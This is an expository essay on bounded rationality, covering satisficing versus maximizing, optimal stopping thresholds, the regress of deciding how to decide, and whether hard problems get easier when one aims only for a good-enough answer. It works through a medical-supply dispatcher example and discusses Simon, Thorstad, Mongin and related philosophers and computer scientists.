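The derivation assumes that the dispatcher knows c and the distribution of values, and that the draws are independent. If she is wrong about the distribution, she may never stop searching. For example, if a flood has cut the roads and no plan is now worth more than 0.7, no plan will meet her threshold of 0.8. With values uniform between 0 and 0.7, her threshold should be about 0.53. Simon's chooser, whose aspiration level falls when satisfactory options are hard to find, would eventually accept a plan and send the truck.

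If she learns about the distribution as she searches, a single threshold may not exist. Suppose that in ordinary weeks every plan is worth 0.5, while in good weeks half the plans are worth 0.6 and half are worth 1. She doesn't know which kind of week it is. If her first plan is worth 0.5, she should take it, because there is nothing better to find. If it is worth 0.6, she should reject it, because the next plan has an even chance of being worth 1. She should therefore accept the worse plan and reject the better one, which no single threshold allows. But Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that thresholds of this kind, called reservation prices, remain optimal under a large class of learning rules.

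A recent application to language models suggests that a searcher can do well without knowing the distribution in advance. A common way to get a good answer from a language model is to generate a fixed number of answers, score each with a second model, and keep the best. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each answer as a draw that uses computation. Its algorithm estimates the upper part of the distribution from the scores so far, calculates a cautiously high reservation value, and stops once the best answer exceeds it. In tests on 200 prompts with four language models and two scoring models, the version that lets the user set a target quality usually matched the quality of the fixed-number method with 15 to 35 per cent fewer answers.

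They offered that version because users may know what would be good enough without being able to put a value on small improvements. This is close to Simon's original reason for using an aspiration level. However, the savings came from settings in which the algorithm could draw dozens or hundreds of answers to the same prompt, so they may not carry over to the dispatcher, who has one afternoon.

Uncertainty about c is sometimes harmless. Weitzman showed that if the cost of each evaluation varies at random and independently of everything else, the searcher can use its average. A harder problem is that c and the value of a plan must be in the same units. I counted treatments above only because they are easy to count; a dispatcher comparing pain relief with safe childbirth has no such unit. Simon granted that if someone could measure pay-offs and the cost of finding alternatives on one scale,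 we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence, but he objected that choosers generally don't know these costs and have no weights for combining the different things they value.

Plans are also not usually independent draws. A sensible planner starts from last week's plan and moves a few crates, so each plan resembles the one before. News that a bridge has washed out changes the value of every plan that uses that road. Weitzman warned that when one option carries information about others, the best search strategy could be very complicated, but he still thought something like his rule should be part of it.

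### From more options to more thought

Drawing another plan is only one way to spend time thinking. The dispatcher could also recheck her demand forecast or find out whether a road is open. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, two computer scientists, proposed in 1991 that an agent treat every computation as an action with a cost and an expected benefit. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a one-step version of their approach, in which the agent continues when the expected improvement from another unit of deliberation exceeds its cost. If V(sₜ) is the value of the agent's position after t units of deliberation, and κ is the cost of another unit, the net value of continuing is

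E[V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(sₜ) − κ

and the agent should go on thinking while this is positive. The reservation value is the special case in which each unit of thought produces one new option.

In a choice between known plans, a computation is worth something only if it might change the choice. Suppose a dispatcher is choosing between two plans. Plan A is worth 0.9 if a certain bridge is open and 0.5 if it is closed. The bridge is open with probability 0.75, so plan A has an expected value of 0.8. Plan B avoids the bridge and is worth 0.7. If the dispatcher phones to ask about the bridge, she has a one-in-four chance of learning that it is closed, in which case she gains 0.2 by switching to plan B. The call is therefore worth 0.05, and she should make it if it costs 0.02. If plan B were worth only 0.4, she would choose plan A whatever she heard, so the call would be worthless.

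Mary can use the same test. Suppose she has thought only of shooting Bob, which would leave one person dead. Let q be the probability that she thinks of the heavy sandbag if she takes another second, and d the probability that the trolley goes over the cliff during that second with all ten passengers. If she keeps thinking for one second and then acts, the expected number of deaths is 10d + (1 − d)(1 − q). This is lower than the one death from shooting Bob now if d is less than q/(9 + q). If she has an even chance of thinking of the sandbag, she should keep thinking unless the chance of disaster is more than about 5 per cent. The calculation counts only deaths, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that killing Bob is wrong for some other reason.

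Looking one step ahead can also make an agent stop too soon. Suppose plan A is certainly worth 0.8, while plan B is worth 1 if two roads are both open and nothing otherwise. Each road is open with probability 0.5, independently of the other. One phone call can't change the dispatcher's choice, because even if she learns that one road is open, plan B has an expected value of only 0.5. By the one-step test, she shouldn't call anyone. But if she calls about the first road, and about the second only if the first is open, she has a one in four chance of finding both open and gaining 0.2 by choosing plan B. That is an expected gain of 0.05. Each call reduces her total by 0.02, and she makes 1.5 calls on average, so she loses 0.03 by calling. She should therefore make the first call.

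An anytime algorithm makes it easier to stop at the right time because it always has an answer ready and keeps improving it as it runs. The dispatcher's software might start with last week's plan and keep swapping crates between clinics, so that she can interrupt it whenever the latest improvements no longer justify the delay. She couldn't do this with an algorithm that produces nothing until it has proved its answer optimal.

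Language-model researchers now use the same trade-off. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) scores a model's reasoning by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting a penalty for each token, a small unit of text that the model processes. The problem is then to stop reasoning when the expected score is highest. Current models aren't necessarily good at this on their own. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Fan and colleagues that reasoning models respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth when dividing a limited number of tokens among questions. Their allocation therefore doesn't fully reflect that tokens used on a minor question are no longer available for an important one.

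### Choosing the planner instead of the plan

*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer 2013, written in the late 1980s) describes a general who needs a battle plan. One colonel can produce a brilliant and safe plan in three days. Another can produce a somewhat risky one in three hours. If both plans were already finished, the general would almost certainly take the first colonel's. But he has to choose a colonel before either plan exists, and if time matters enough, he should choose the second.

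Hansson and Mayer used the example to criticize programs that guarantee the shortest route to a goal. Such a program has to find a route and also verify that no shorter one exists, which can take exponentially long. They argued that if computing time counts as part of a solution's quality, no program can guarantee the best solution overall. A program that did would have to examine only the steps on the best route, since any other work would make the solution slower and therefore worse. But then it couldn't verify that the route was the best.

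They proposed choosing among algorithms by expected utility instead. In one test, a system chose how many moves ahead a simple program should look when solving the Eight Puzzle, a small sliding-tile game. The hypothetical user cared about the length of the solution and the time taken to find it. The system's choice was the best available 88.3 per cent of the time, and even its worst choices lost less than 0.1 per cent of the attainable utility. This is encouraging, though a sliding-tile puzzle is much easier to model than a supply chain.

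In the 1990s, Russell and the computer scientist Devika Subramanian developed a general version of this idea, called bounded optimality. A program is bounded optimal for a given machine and environment if no other program that could run on that machine would do better there in expectation. The standard applies to the program as a whole, so a bounded-optimal program may sometimes choose a bad plan. It may also use a threshold of 0.8 without calculating it, in which case the designer has to find the threshold. For a consequentialist, this raises the question of whether to judge the dispatcher's particular choice or the procedure that led to it.

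### A price on information

A reservation value divides options sharply into those the agent should accept and those she should reject. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model a chooser who has no such cutoff. She starts with some probability p₀(x) of choosing each option x, and by thinking changes this to a new probability p(x). Ortega and Braun assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, that costs add up over successive steps, and that reaching a less probable result costs more. It follows that the cost must be proportional to the logarithm of the probability. The chooser then maximizes

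Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

where U(x) is the utility of option x. The first sum is expected utility and the second measures how far she has moved from her starting point. A high β means that processing information is cheap. The solution is to make p(x) proportional to p₀(x)e^(βU(x)), so that better options become more probable without becoming certain.

If the dispatcher starts out equally likely to choose a plan worth 0.9 and a plan worth 0.7, she chooses the better one about 55 per cent of the time when β = 1 and about 88 per cent of the time when β = 10. At β = 0 she keeps to her initial habits, and as β grows without limit she becomes a perfect maximizer.

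Ortega and Braun connect this to search by showing that β behaves much like the number of random draws from which a chooser takes the best. More draws make a good choice more likely, but each additional draw helps less than the one before, and at some point the improvement is too small to justify the extra computation.

However, the model measures information, which can differ greatly from working time. Narrowing 1,048,576 equally likely plans to one takes 20 halvings, so in this model it requires only 20 times as much information as choosing between two plans. Checking the plans one by one, at half an hour each, would take the dispatcher about 60 years, even if she worked day and night. Ortega and Braun leave to future work how their measure relates to the time and memory that algorithms require.

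They also assume that the chooser searches at random until her resources run out, without reasoning about her limits. If she had to solve the equation above before acting, she would face a harder problem than someone with no limits at all. Under this assumption, the trade-off appears only in an observer's description of what she does.

### Satisficing, or maximizing with costs?

A dispatcher who takes the first plan worth at least 0.8 behaves like Simon's satisficer. But her threshold came from maximizing expected value, so it isn't obvious that she counts as one.

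Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, thinks the answer depends on why the dispatcher stops. A satisficer stops because she believes her option is good enough, whereas a "subtle" optimizer stops because the expected benefit of looking further does not exceed the cost. With a plan worth 0.8 in hand, the dispatcher has a 0.2 probability of finding a better one on the next draw, and it would be better by 0.1 on average. The expected benefit is therefore 0.02, exactly what the draw costs. If she stops for that reason, she is a subtle optimizer, even if a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 would have stopped at the same plan.

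The two also need different information. The satisficer needs to know her threshold and the value of the plan in front of her, while the subtle optimizer needs to know the chance of finding a better plan, how much better it would be, and the cost of looking. If the cost of delay doubled, the subtle optimizer would lower her threshold from 0.8 to about 0.72, but a satisficer who wants ten days' supply for every clinic might still want ten days.

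Simon had already seen economists turn his idea back into maximization. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he recalled George Stigler's influential 1961 theory of search, in which someone buying a second-hand car, for example, should search until the cost equals the marginal return. Simon accepted the mathematics, which matched his own earlier calculation for a house seller. He also allowed that adjusting aspiration levels with experience might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs. But he valued satisficing because it spared people from estimating the marginal costs and returns of searching.

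Simon's point is about how people can decide, and it doesn't show that anything other than maximizing makes their decisions right. The dispatcher satisfices, but her justification is that no other way of searching has a higher expected value, so her satisficing isn't proper in Tenenbaum's terms.

The difference matters in ethics because a threshold justified this way doesn't let her choose whether to stop. With a plan worth 0.75, another evaluation has an expected gain of 0.031 against a loss of 0.02, so she must go on. With a plan worth 0.85, the expected gain is only 0.011, so she must stop, and she would act wrongly if she kept looking for a better plan while patients went home. Basic satisficing with a threshold of 0.7 would permit her to stop in either case, and gives no obvious reason to forbid her from continuing.

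Schmidtz resists describing all satisficing as subtle optimizing, because people often don't make the necessary calculations and lack the information to make them. A friend of his, Jay Rosenberg, listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to take the first one that had at least 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw had 85 per cent, and he bought it and stayed there. Schmidtz thinks this kind of rule makes most sense when people know exactly what they want. When they don't, they usually do better to set a time limit and take the option they like best by then.

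Schmidtz agrees, however, that satisficing is valuable only as a means. It is reasonable to accept a satisfactory house because we have other goals besides finding a house. Like Pettit, he thinks it irrational to choose the worse of two known options just because it is satisfactory. He disagrees with the maximizer mainly about how much calculation the means require. Someone choosing toothpaste could try to work out exactly when further searching stops being worthwhile, but that would take more effort than the choice deserves.

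The dispatcher's numbers support him on this. Any threshold between 0.7 and 0.85 lowers her expected value by less than 0.02 compared with the ideal one, which is less than she loses by evaluating a single plan. If she already has a threshold in that range, even a strict maximizer should advise her not to spend half an hour improving it.

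## The regress of deciding how to decide, and whether act or procedure is judged

A dispatcher whose threshold is already close to the ideal one can leave it alone, but she may not know it is close. If she has always accepted any plan worth at least 0.5, working out the ideal threshold would raise her average result from 0.71 to 0.8, so she should do the work even if it takes 0.02 off the result. But she can't find out how far off her threshold is without doing much of the calculation she was deciding whether to do.

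The statistician Leonard Savage raised this difficulty in 1967. The ordinary theory of expected utility implies that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should compute the digit first, even if the computation would cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox.

### No level counts its own cost

In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes the difficulty as a series of levels. At the lowest level, the dispatcher chooses a plan. One level up, she chooses a method for choosing plans, such as taking the first one worth at least 0.8, or examining six and taking the best. Above that, she chooses a way of choosing methods, such as working through the equations, asking her colleague, or doing what she did last week. Each choice takes effort and she can make it well or badly, which is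 the reason for adding a level above it. The same is true of the choice at the top level, so there is always a reason to add another.

In daily life, people stop deciding how to decide at some point. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop there.

An infinite series is not an objection in itself, though the philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought it was. He argued in 1949 that intelligent action can't always need intelligent planning beforehand, because the planning would then need planning too. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin replies in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000) that game theorists routinely assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on without end, and nobody finds this absurd. In his view, a regress of decisions does harm only if it never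 settles. If every level from the third upwards gave a threshold of 0.8, the dispatcher could ignore them all.

Mongin's example of a regress that may not settle is a firm that employs programmers to work out its most profitable output. The first calculation ignores what the programmers are paid. The second looks for the rule r that maximizes

U(e, r(e)) − C₁(e, r)

where e is the wage rate, r(e) is the output that the rule sets at that wage, U is profit, and C₁ is the cost of running the rule. This can favour a different rule from the first calculation. It also takes up programmers' time, which only a third calculation would include. As Mongin puts it, no programme automatically takes account of its own cost.

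He then assumes that a rule takes more computation to run if it contains more distinct decisions. The dispatcher might have a rule that sends the truck over the bridge when it is open and through the hills when it is closed. On a day when the bridge is open, "always use the bridge" gives the same route with less computation, so it is the better rule at the second level. On a day when the bridge is closed, "always use the hills" is better for the same reason. Her method for choosing between these simple rules therefore has two branches of its own, and at the third level a simpler method replaces it. This goes on forever unless the best rule at the start was to do the same thing in all circumstances.

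Mongin presents this as an argument against optimization, not as an impossibility theorem. It assumes that the same circumstances affect the effort of deciding at every level, which need not be true of the depot. The dispatcher chooses a plan every week but might review her threshold only once a year. Spending half an hour to improve a threshold of 0.7 isn't worthwhile for a single delivery, but with weekly deliveries it would be by the second week. Higher levels can therefore take less effort as they come up less often, although she still has to decide when a review is due.

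### Stopping somewhere

Pettit raised a related problem when he called the saving of computation an "essential by-product", borrowing Jon Elster's idea of states, such as spontaneity, that people can't bring about by aiming at them. A dispatcher who takes the first plan above her usual threshold may save half an hour. A maximizer in her place will first want to know whether that saving is worth the risk of missing a better plan. If she spends half an hour finding out, she loses the saving, even if she learns that she should have taken the first plan at once.

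She won't always lose it, because she could make a two-minute guess, or do the calculation once in a quiet month and rely on the result afterwards. The argument also doesn't count against maximizing as a criterion of rightness. Pettit and Brennan (1986) argued in *Restrictive consequentialism* that evaluating options by their probable value can be suitable even when selecting them that way is unwise.

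Elster's own solution, proposed in 1983, was for the agent to decide at some level to stop deliberating and act, and to do this by satisficing. Dascal (1988), in *Rational-choice explanation*, says that Elster proposed satisficing to replace optimality as the foundation of a general account of rationality.

Thorstad agrees that people have to make some decisions without deliberating about how to make them. But he thinks Elster has assumed what he needed to show. Someone who stops deliberating may not act satisfactorily. Satisficing also requires decisions. The dispatcher has to set a threshold, put the plans in some order, and know when to lower the threshold if no plan meets it. She can deliberate about each of these decisions, which continues the regress.

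Mongin gives Elster some support. He considers routines of the form "optimize up to some level, then keep to the result", which are guaranteed to settle, whereas optimizing at every level may not. But he concedes that these routines may be grossly inefficient. "Take the first plan you draw" also settles, yet it gives the dispatcher 0.48, where a threshold of 0.8 would give her 0.8. Elster can therefore end the regress, but he needs some other reason to think that the result is good.

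That reason might not come from deliberation. Thorstad cites psychological work suggesting that people regulate their thinking largely by feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right or that something has gone wrong. A dispatcher who feels uneasy about a plan looks at it again without first choosing a method for deciding whether to look. Her unease is useful if it tends to come when another look would help, and years of experience at the depot may have made it more likely to come at those times.

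### Following the series to the end

Economists have also tried to analyse the whole regress. Mongin and Bernard Walliser published a formal treatment in 1988. Lipman (1991) took a different approach in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* and reached different conclusions.

In one of his examples, someone can choose between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The chooser has all the information he needs, yet he doesn't know which option is better. A realistic model must therefore treat the bet's payoff as uncertain to him and include ways of finding it out among his options. He may also be uncertain how hard the computation would be, so the model must include ways of finding that out too.

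Lipman asks whether a model can be complete, meaning that it represents the agent's uncertainty about every option and counts every way of resolving that uncertainty as an option. The finite levels are not generally enough, because someone could plan to think about the first level, then the second, and so on, and that plan doesn't belong to any finite level. But if there is a limit to how many aspects of his uncertainty a single computation can draw on, a long enough series, continued beyond all the finite levels, reaches a point where there is nothing to add. The theorist builds this series, while the agent only chooses the option that looks best to him.

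This is of little practical help to the dispatcher. The proof doesn't tell anyone how to construct the complete model, and it takes her impressions of the options as given, even if they are wildly wrong. No procedure in the model can resolve the uncertainty about itself, either. Lipman does show that economists can consistently assume that someone with limited rationality uses the procedure she perceives as best. But this leaves out whether her perception is accurate, which is important for ethics because patients may suffer if it is wrong.

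### A good rule and a worse plan

The other paradox in Thorstad's title arises when a sensible procedure produces a poor choice. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort it takes. In Thorstad's example, someone booking a conference hotel insists on a room within five miles. She turns down an excellent cheap room six miles away and books a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range.

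Something similar could happen at the depot. Suppose the dispatcher takes the first plan that gives each of the 20 clinics at least ten days' supply, and no other procedure open to her would do more good on average once we count the delays. The third plan on her list gives 19 clinics fourteen days' supply and the remaining clinic nine, but that clinic is across the road and could easily send someone over for more. She rejects the plan because it misses the ten-day minimum, and eventually chooses the seventh, which gives every clinic exactly ten days. A few minutes' thought would have shown her that the third plan was better. But if she gave that much thought to every plan that narrowly failed, the truck would usually leave too late.

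The next truck is delayed, which is common. On the twelfth day, a woman at a remote clinic dies after giving birth because the clinic has run out of oxytocin. Was it right to send the seventh plan?

Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". The dispatcher's deliberation was appropriate, so by this definition her choice was rational, and if we extend the idea to ethics, her act was right. This removes Knight's paradox, because a good procedure can then never lead to a bad choice.

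Thorstad objects that this hides mistakes. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They may still be managing their attention reasonably well, since they take longer to answer and feel less sure than people given a version with no tempting wrong answer. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible policy for when to check will let some errors through. We can then call the policy rational and the answer irrational. Someone who judges the answer only by the policy behind it can't say this. Similarly, under Simon's definition, the dispatcher can't say that she picked the wrong plan.

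Slote would also approve of the seventh plan if ten days' supply is good enough, but for a different reason. He lowers the standard for the act itself, so the plan would pass even if she had picked it at random. But suppose that after a flood she sensibly lowered her minimum and sent a plan that gave one clinic four days' supply, when a plan further down the list would have given it six. If four days isn't enough, the act is wrong by Slote's standard, however careful she was.

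Thorstad objects to lowering the standard because people usually take back their choices when someone shows them a better option. If the colleague had pointed out the third plan while the truck was still in the yard, the dispatcher would probably have reloaded it rather than say that ten days was enough.

His own solution, which he calls level separation, is to judge the act and the procedure separately and hold both to a maximizing standard. The dispatcher's procedure was right because no other procedure had a higher expected value, but her act was wrong because the third plan had a higher expected value than the seventh. The two judgments can differ because time spent deliberating counts against a procedure but not against a plan, since the woman at the clinic needs the same medicine whether the dispatcher planned for five minutes or five hours.

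| How we judge the act | Seventh plan, by the ten-day rule | Seventh plan, by dart | Four-day plan, after careful thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the procedure behind it | Right | Wrong | Right |
| By whether it is good enough | Right | Right | Wrong |
| By whether a better act was available | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Level separation also offers an answer to the regress. Thorstad says that an agent faces a separate decision problem at each level where she really has options, which for human beings probably means only the first few. Each problem can have a best answer, and at the twelfth level the best answer may be not to deliberate at all. Mongin's regress is a problem because optimizing at one level can overturn the result of optimizing at the level below. On Thorstad's view we should expect this, since each level is a different decision problem. The dispatcher still gets no method for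 finding the best answer at any level, but an unexamined habit can meet Thorstad's standard, provided that no other way of choosing would have done better.

### Whether the dispatcher is to blame

Thorstad thinks people can deserve blame for what they do even when they deliberated well. He describes a mother who is so occupied with feeding and educating her children and keeping the lights on that she has little attention left for the terms of a loan. She borrows too much, can't repay it, and the family is evicted. He thinks she divided her attention rationally, but that her family can blame her for taking the loan. From this he concludes that taking it was irrational.

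The dead woman's family might blame the dispatcher in the same way, since the dispatcher had the third plan in front of her and turned it down over one day's supply for a clinic across the road. But their anger doesn't show that she deserves blame. If she couldn't have followed a better procedure, she has a good excuse, which normally removes blame without making the act right. Thorstad could give up his claim about blame and still hold that the act was wrong.

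A consequentialist can also judge blame by its consequences. If the depot's manager reprimands her for rejecting the third plan, she may agonize over every near miss, and more patients will go home untreated while the truck waits. The manager should therefore ask whether her procedure could be better, and leave her alone if it couldn't. This fits the last part of Thorstad's view, that in most contexts the quality of a decision procedure deserves at least as much emphasis as the quality of the choice it led to.

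The case against the dispatcher is weaker if she never saw the better plan, say because it was number 900 on the list and she stopped at number seven. Whether she acted wrongly then depends on how we calculate expected value. On the classical theory that troubled Savage, she is answerable for everything her information implies. Her figures for stocks, roads and demand imply that plan 900 is better, so sending the seventh plan was wrong. But if we allow her to be uncertain about what her own figures imply, as Lipman does, then plan 900 is of unknown quality until she examines it, and sending it unread would have been reckless. The seventh plan had the highest expected value of any she could have sent at that moment, so both her act and her procedure were right.

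A maximizer who calculates expected value this more lenient way will therefore find fewer right procedures that lead to wrong acts. The third plan is a harder case, because she had its figures and only failed to compare them with the seventh plan's.

### Maxims with exceptions

Simon's rule rejected the third plan as quickly as it would have rejected one that left a clinic with nothing. Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, propose a more flexible procedure. They think people should generally follow moral maxims, such as "do no harm", but should break them in circumstances that they try to define exactly. They compare this with chess, where players learn to control the centre of the board but should give it up if they see a way to force checkmate in three moves.

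An agent who follows a maxim has two decisions to make. She first decides whether to consider breaking it. Only if she does consider it does she work out whether breaking it would be better. Suppose that following the maxim is worth 0, and that breaking it is equally likely to gain or lose 2N. If she finds out which, she will break the maxim only when she would gain by it. Deliberation is therefore worth

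½ × 2N + ½ × 0 = N

and she should deliberate only if N is greater than the cost.

Suppose the dispatcher's maxim is to give every clinic ten days' supply, and that evaluating any plan, including an exception, means that ten patients go home untreated. If a plan that breaks the maxim would allow either 12 more treatments or 12 fewer, deliberating about it gains six treatments on average, fewer than the ten it loses, so she should reject the plan without deliberating. If the difference could be 200 treatments either way, deliberating gains 100 on average, and she should look more closely. The third plan offered four extra days' supply for 19 clinics, so it probably deserved a closer look. If she could have spotted such plans at a glance, the ten-day rule wasn't the best procedure available to her.

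Maxims would also help Mary. Her threshold of two deaths let her settle for shooting Bob, whereas a maxim against killing would make her look for another way to stop the trolley if she had a second to spare.

Maxims don't permit an agent to choose an option she knows is worse. The philosopher W. D. Ross imagined a choice between keeping a promise, which would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it to produce 1,001 units for someone else. He thought that we should keep the promise. Agrawal and Danks can agree if the agent would have to work out the figures herself, since one extra unit is hardly worth the effort. But if she already has the figures, she has no effort to save, and their rule seems to require her to break the promise. They assume a maximizing criterion of rightness, at least for the sake of argument, and accept that a defensible procedure sometimes leads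 to acts that aren't right, which puts them close to Thorstad.

They also explain why some maxims should be hard to override. In Russian roulette, a player has a five-in-six chance of a small thrill and a one-in-six chance of death. If she decides whether to play by imagining a few games, and imagines each outcome as often as it would really happen, she may not imagine dying. Ten imagined games have only about an 84 per cent chance of including a death, and she would need 51 to raise that chance to 99.99 per cent. Agrawal and Danks adopt a proposal by Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu that people should imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur. They say that one imagined game would then be enough, but under the formula they print, each game has only an even chance of including a death, so she would need about 14 rather than 51. With a firm maxim against playing, she would not need to imagine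 any. A dispatcher who imagines an ordinary week or two may similarly overlook the week when a clinic runs out of oxytocin, so she has good reason to adopt a minimum stock level and almost never go below it.

The regress applies to maxims as well as thresholds, because estimating N is itself a computation. Agrawal and Danks reply that people only approximate the calculation, and that their proposal works only if the first decision is easy. As evidence that people adjust how much they think, they cite research on when people rely on habit and when they plan ahead. They also mention the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Players tend to give away a smaller share when the sum is larger. They may be reconsidering a norm of fairness because more is at stake, or they may just find generosity harder when it costs them more.

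Agrawal and Danks leave open how people make the first decision and whether the shortcuts they use come from individual development or evolution, but they expect people to learn finer maxims from experience or a teacher. A new dispatcher who can't yet tell which near misses deserve a second look might therefore do best to ask her predecessor.

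## Whether aiming at a threshold saves computation

The new dispatcher's predecessor might tell her to stop comparing plans and find one that gives every clinic ten days' supply. This saves work if such plans are common. When one plan in five was worth at least 0.8, she needed only five draws on average. But if only one of the 1,048,576 plans meets the ten-day target, drawing at random will take her as long as searching for the best plan.

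Drawing plans at random is a poor method, and a cleverer one might find a good enough plan much faster. However, no method can find a good enough plan quickly for every threshold unless the best plan can also be found quickly.

### Finding the best plan with threshold questions

Suppose that every plan's value is a whole number from 0 to 1,000,000, and that a program can quickly answer the question "is there a plan worth at least k?" for any k. The dispatcher starts with k = 500,000, then tries 750,000 if the answer is yes or 250,000 if it is no. Each answer halves the range in which the best value can lie. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 questions are enough to find the best value.

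Suppose the best value is 731,406. She now asks whether any plan worth that much sends supplies to the first clinic today. The same program can answer this, because settling one delivery leaves a smaller version of the same problem. She includes the clinic if the answer is yes and leaves it out otherwise. She does the same for each of the other clinics, and after 20 more questions she has the best plan.

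If finding the best plan is hard, some of the threshold questions must be hard too. Others are trivial, such as whether any plan is worth at least 0, since every plan is. The dispatcher doesn't know in advance whether her own threshold question will be hard or trivial.

She might want only a satisfactory plan, not an answer about whether one exists. But a method that always finds one within an hour, if there is one, also gives that answer, because an hour without success means that there is none. Without such a method, she can lower her threshold when her search fails, as Simon's chooser does, but she may then lower it even though a satisfactory plan exists.

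Computer scientists usually count a problem as easy if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that are easy in this sense. NP is the class in which a "yes" comes with evidence that is easy to check. The dispatcher's question is in NP, because anyone shown a plan worth at least k can confirm the "yes" by adding up the plan's value. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, give the example of an employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. This is already a satisficing task, since 300 will do even if a group of 400 exists. But nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. Tens of thousands of such problems, called NP-complete, are equivalent in the sense that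 a fast method for one would provide a fast method for all.

As of early December 2026, nobody has settled whether P equals NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe it doesn't. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, called VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, while Lance Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime.

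In October, OpenAI had also disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the three-variable version of satisfiability must grow exponentially. Satisfiability is the problem of meeting a list of either-or conditions. The new algorithm takes less than exponential time but still more than any fixed power of the problem's size, and it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) point out in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The limits described below therefore still stand if P ≠ NP.

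Checking a plan seems to be much easier than finding one, which can make a sensible chooser look inconsistent. MacIver's *NP-hardness in preference elicitation* describes a choice between three rewards. At the depot, a donor could offer 1,000 doses unconditionally, 1,100 doses if a particular proposed plan would serve every clinic, or 1,200 doses if at least one plan would. Checking the proposed plan takes a minute, but finding out whether any plan works would take more effort than the extra doses are worth.

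The dispatcher should prefer the third offer to the second, since it yields more whenever the second yields anything. If the plan included in the second offer works, she should prefer that offer to the first. But if she has only the first and third offers, she should take the first, a certain 1,000 doses, unless she is already fairly confident that some plan works. So she seems to prefer the third to the second, the second to the first, and the first to the third. MacIver takes this as a barrier to satisfying the classical axioms of rational choice when computation isn't free. The inconsistency is milder than it looks, because once she has checked that the plan in the second offer works, she knows that the third offer will succeed too. Removing the second offer therefore removes that information as well as an option.

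In ethics, checking even one option can take a lot of computation. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, model an online community in which a moderator can sanction either two extremists alone or also a third person who connects them to the moderates. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, the wider sanction scores −0.09 and the narrower one −0.30. But resentment builds up, and over an unlimited period the wider sanction scores −0.96 and the narrower one −0.63. A moderator who looked only two steps ahead and accepted anything above −0.2 would choose the wrong sanction. Her threshold saves her from comparing options, but she still has to work out what each option would do.

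### When close to the best is easy, and when it isn't

The dispatcher could also aim for a plan worth at least 95 per cent of the best. How much work this saves varies greatly from one hard problem to another.

If the choices about which clinics to supply affect one another only through the truck's weight limit, she has a knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a value and the aim is to pack the most valuable load within the limit. One exact method goes through the clinics in turn and keeps a table of the lightest load that reaches each possible total value. The table is manageable when the values are small whole numbers but enormous when they have many digits.

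She can make the numbers smaller by rounding. Let n be the number of clinics, V the value of the most valuable single delivery that fits on the truck, and ε the fraction of the best plan's value that she is willing to lose. She rounds each value down to a multiple of εV/n. Each delivery loses at most εV/n, so a whole plan loses at most εV. The best plan is worth at least V, because she could send the most valuable delivery alone. The plan with the highest rounded value is therefore worth at least 1 − ε times as much as the best plan.

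Measured in units of εV/n, each delivery is worth at most n/ε, so the table needs about n³/ε entries. For 100 clinics and a loss of at most 5 per cent, this is 20 million entries, which a computer can fill in quickly. By comparison, there are about 10³⁰ possible plans. Reducing the permitted loss to 1 per cent multiplies the work by five. Here a lower standard does take less work, and she can choose how much accuracy to give up.

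Aiming at a threshold helps less with three-variable satisfiability. Suppose 800 village councils each send the dispatcher three requests about three different clinics. Each request is either to supply a clinic today or to leave it until next week. A council is satisfied if she grants at least one of its requests. If she tosses a coin for each clinic, each council has a one in eight chance of getting nothing it asked for, so she satisfies 700 councils on average.

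She can also guarantee 700 without relying on luck. She decides one clinic at a time, and each time picks the option that would satisfy more councils on average if she tossed coins for the remaining clinics. The better option is at least as good as the average of the two, so her expected total never falls below 700.

The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that if P ≠ NP, no fast method can always beat 7/8 of the conditions by any fixed margin, even on lists where all of them can be satisfied. Satisfying 87.5 per cent is easy, but guaranteeing 88 per cent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

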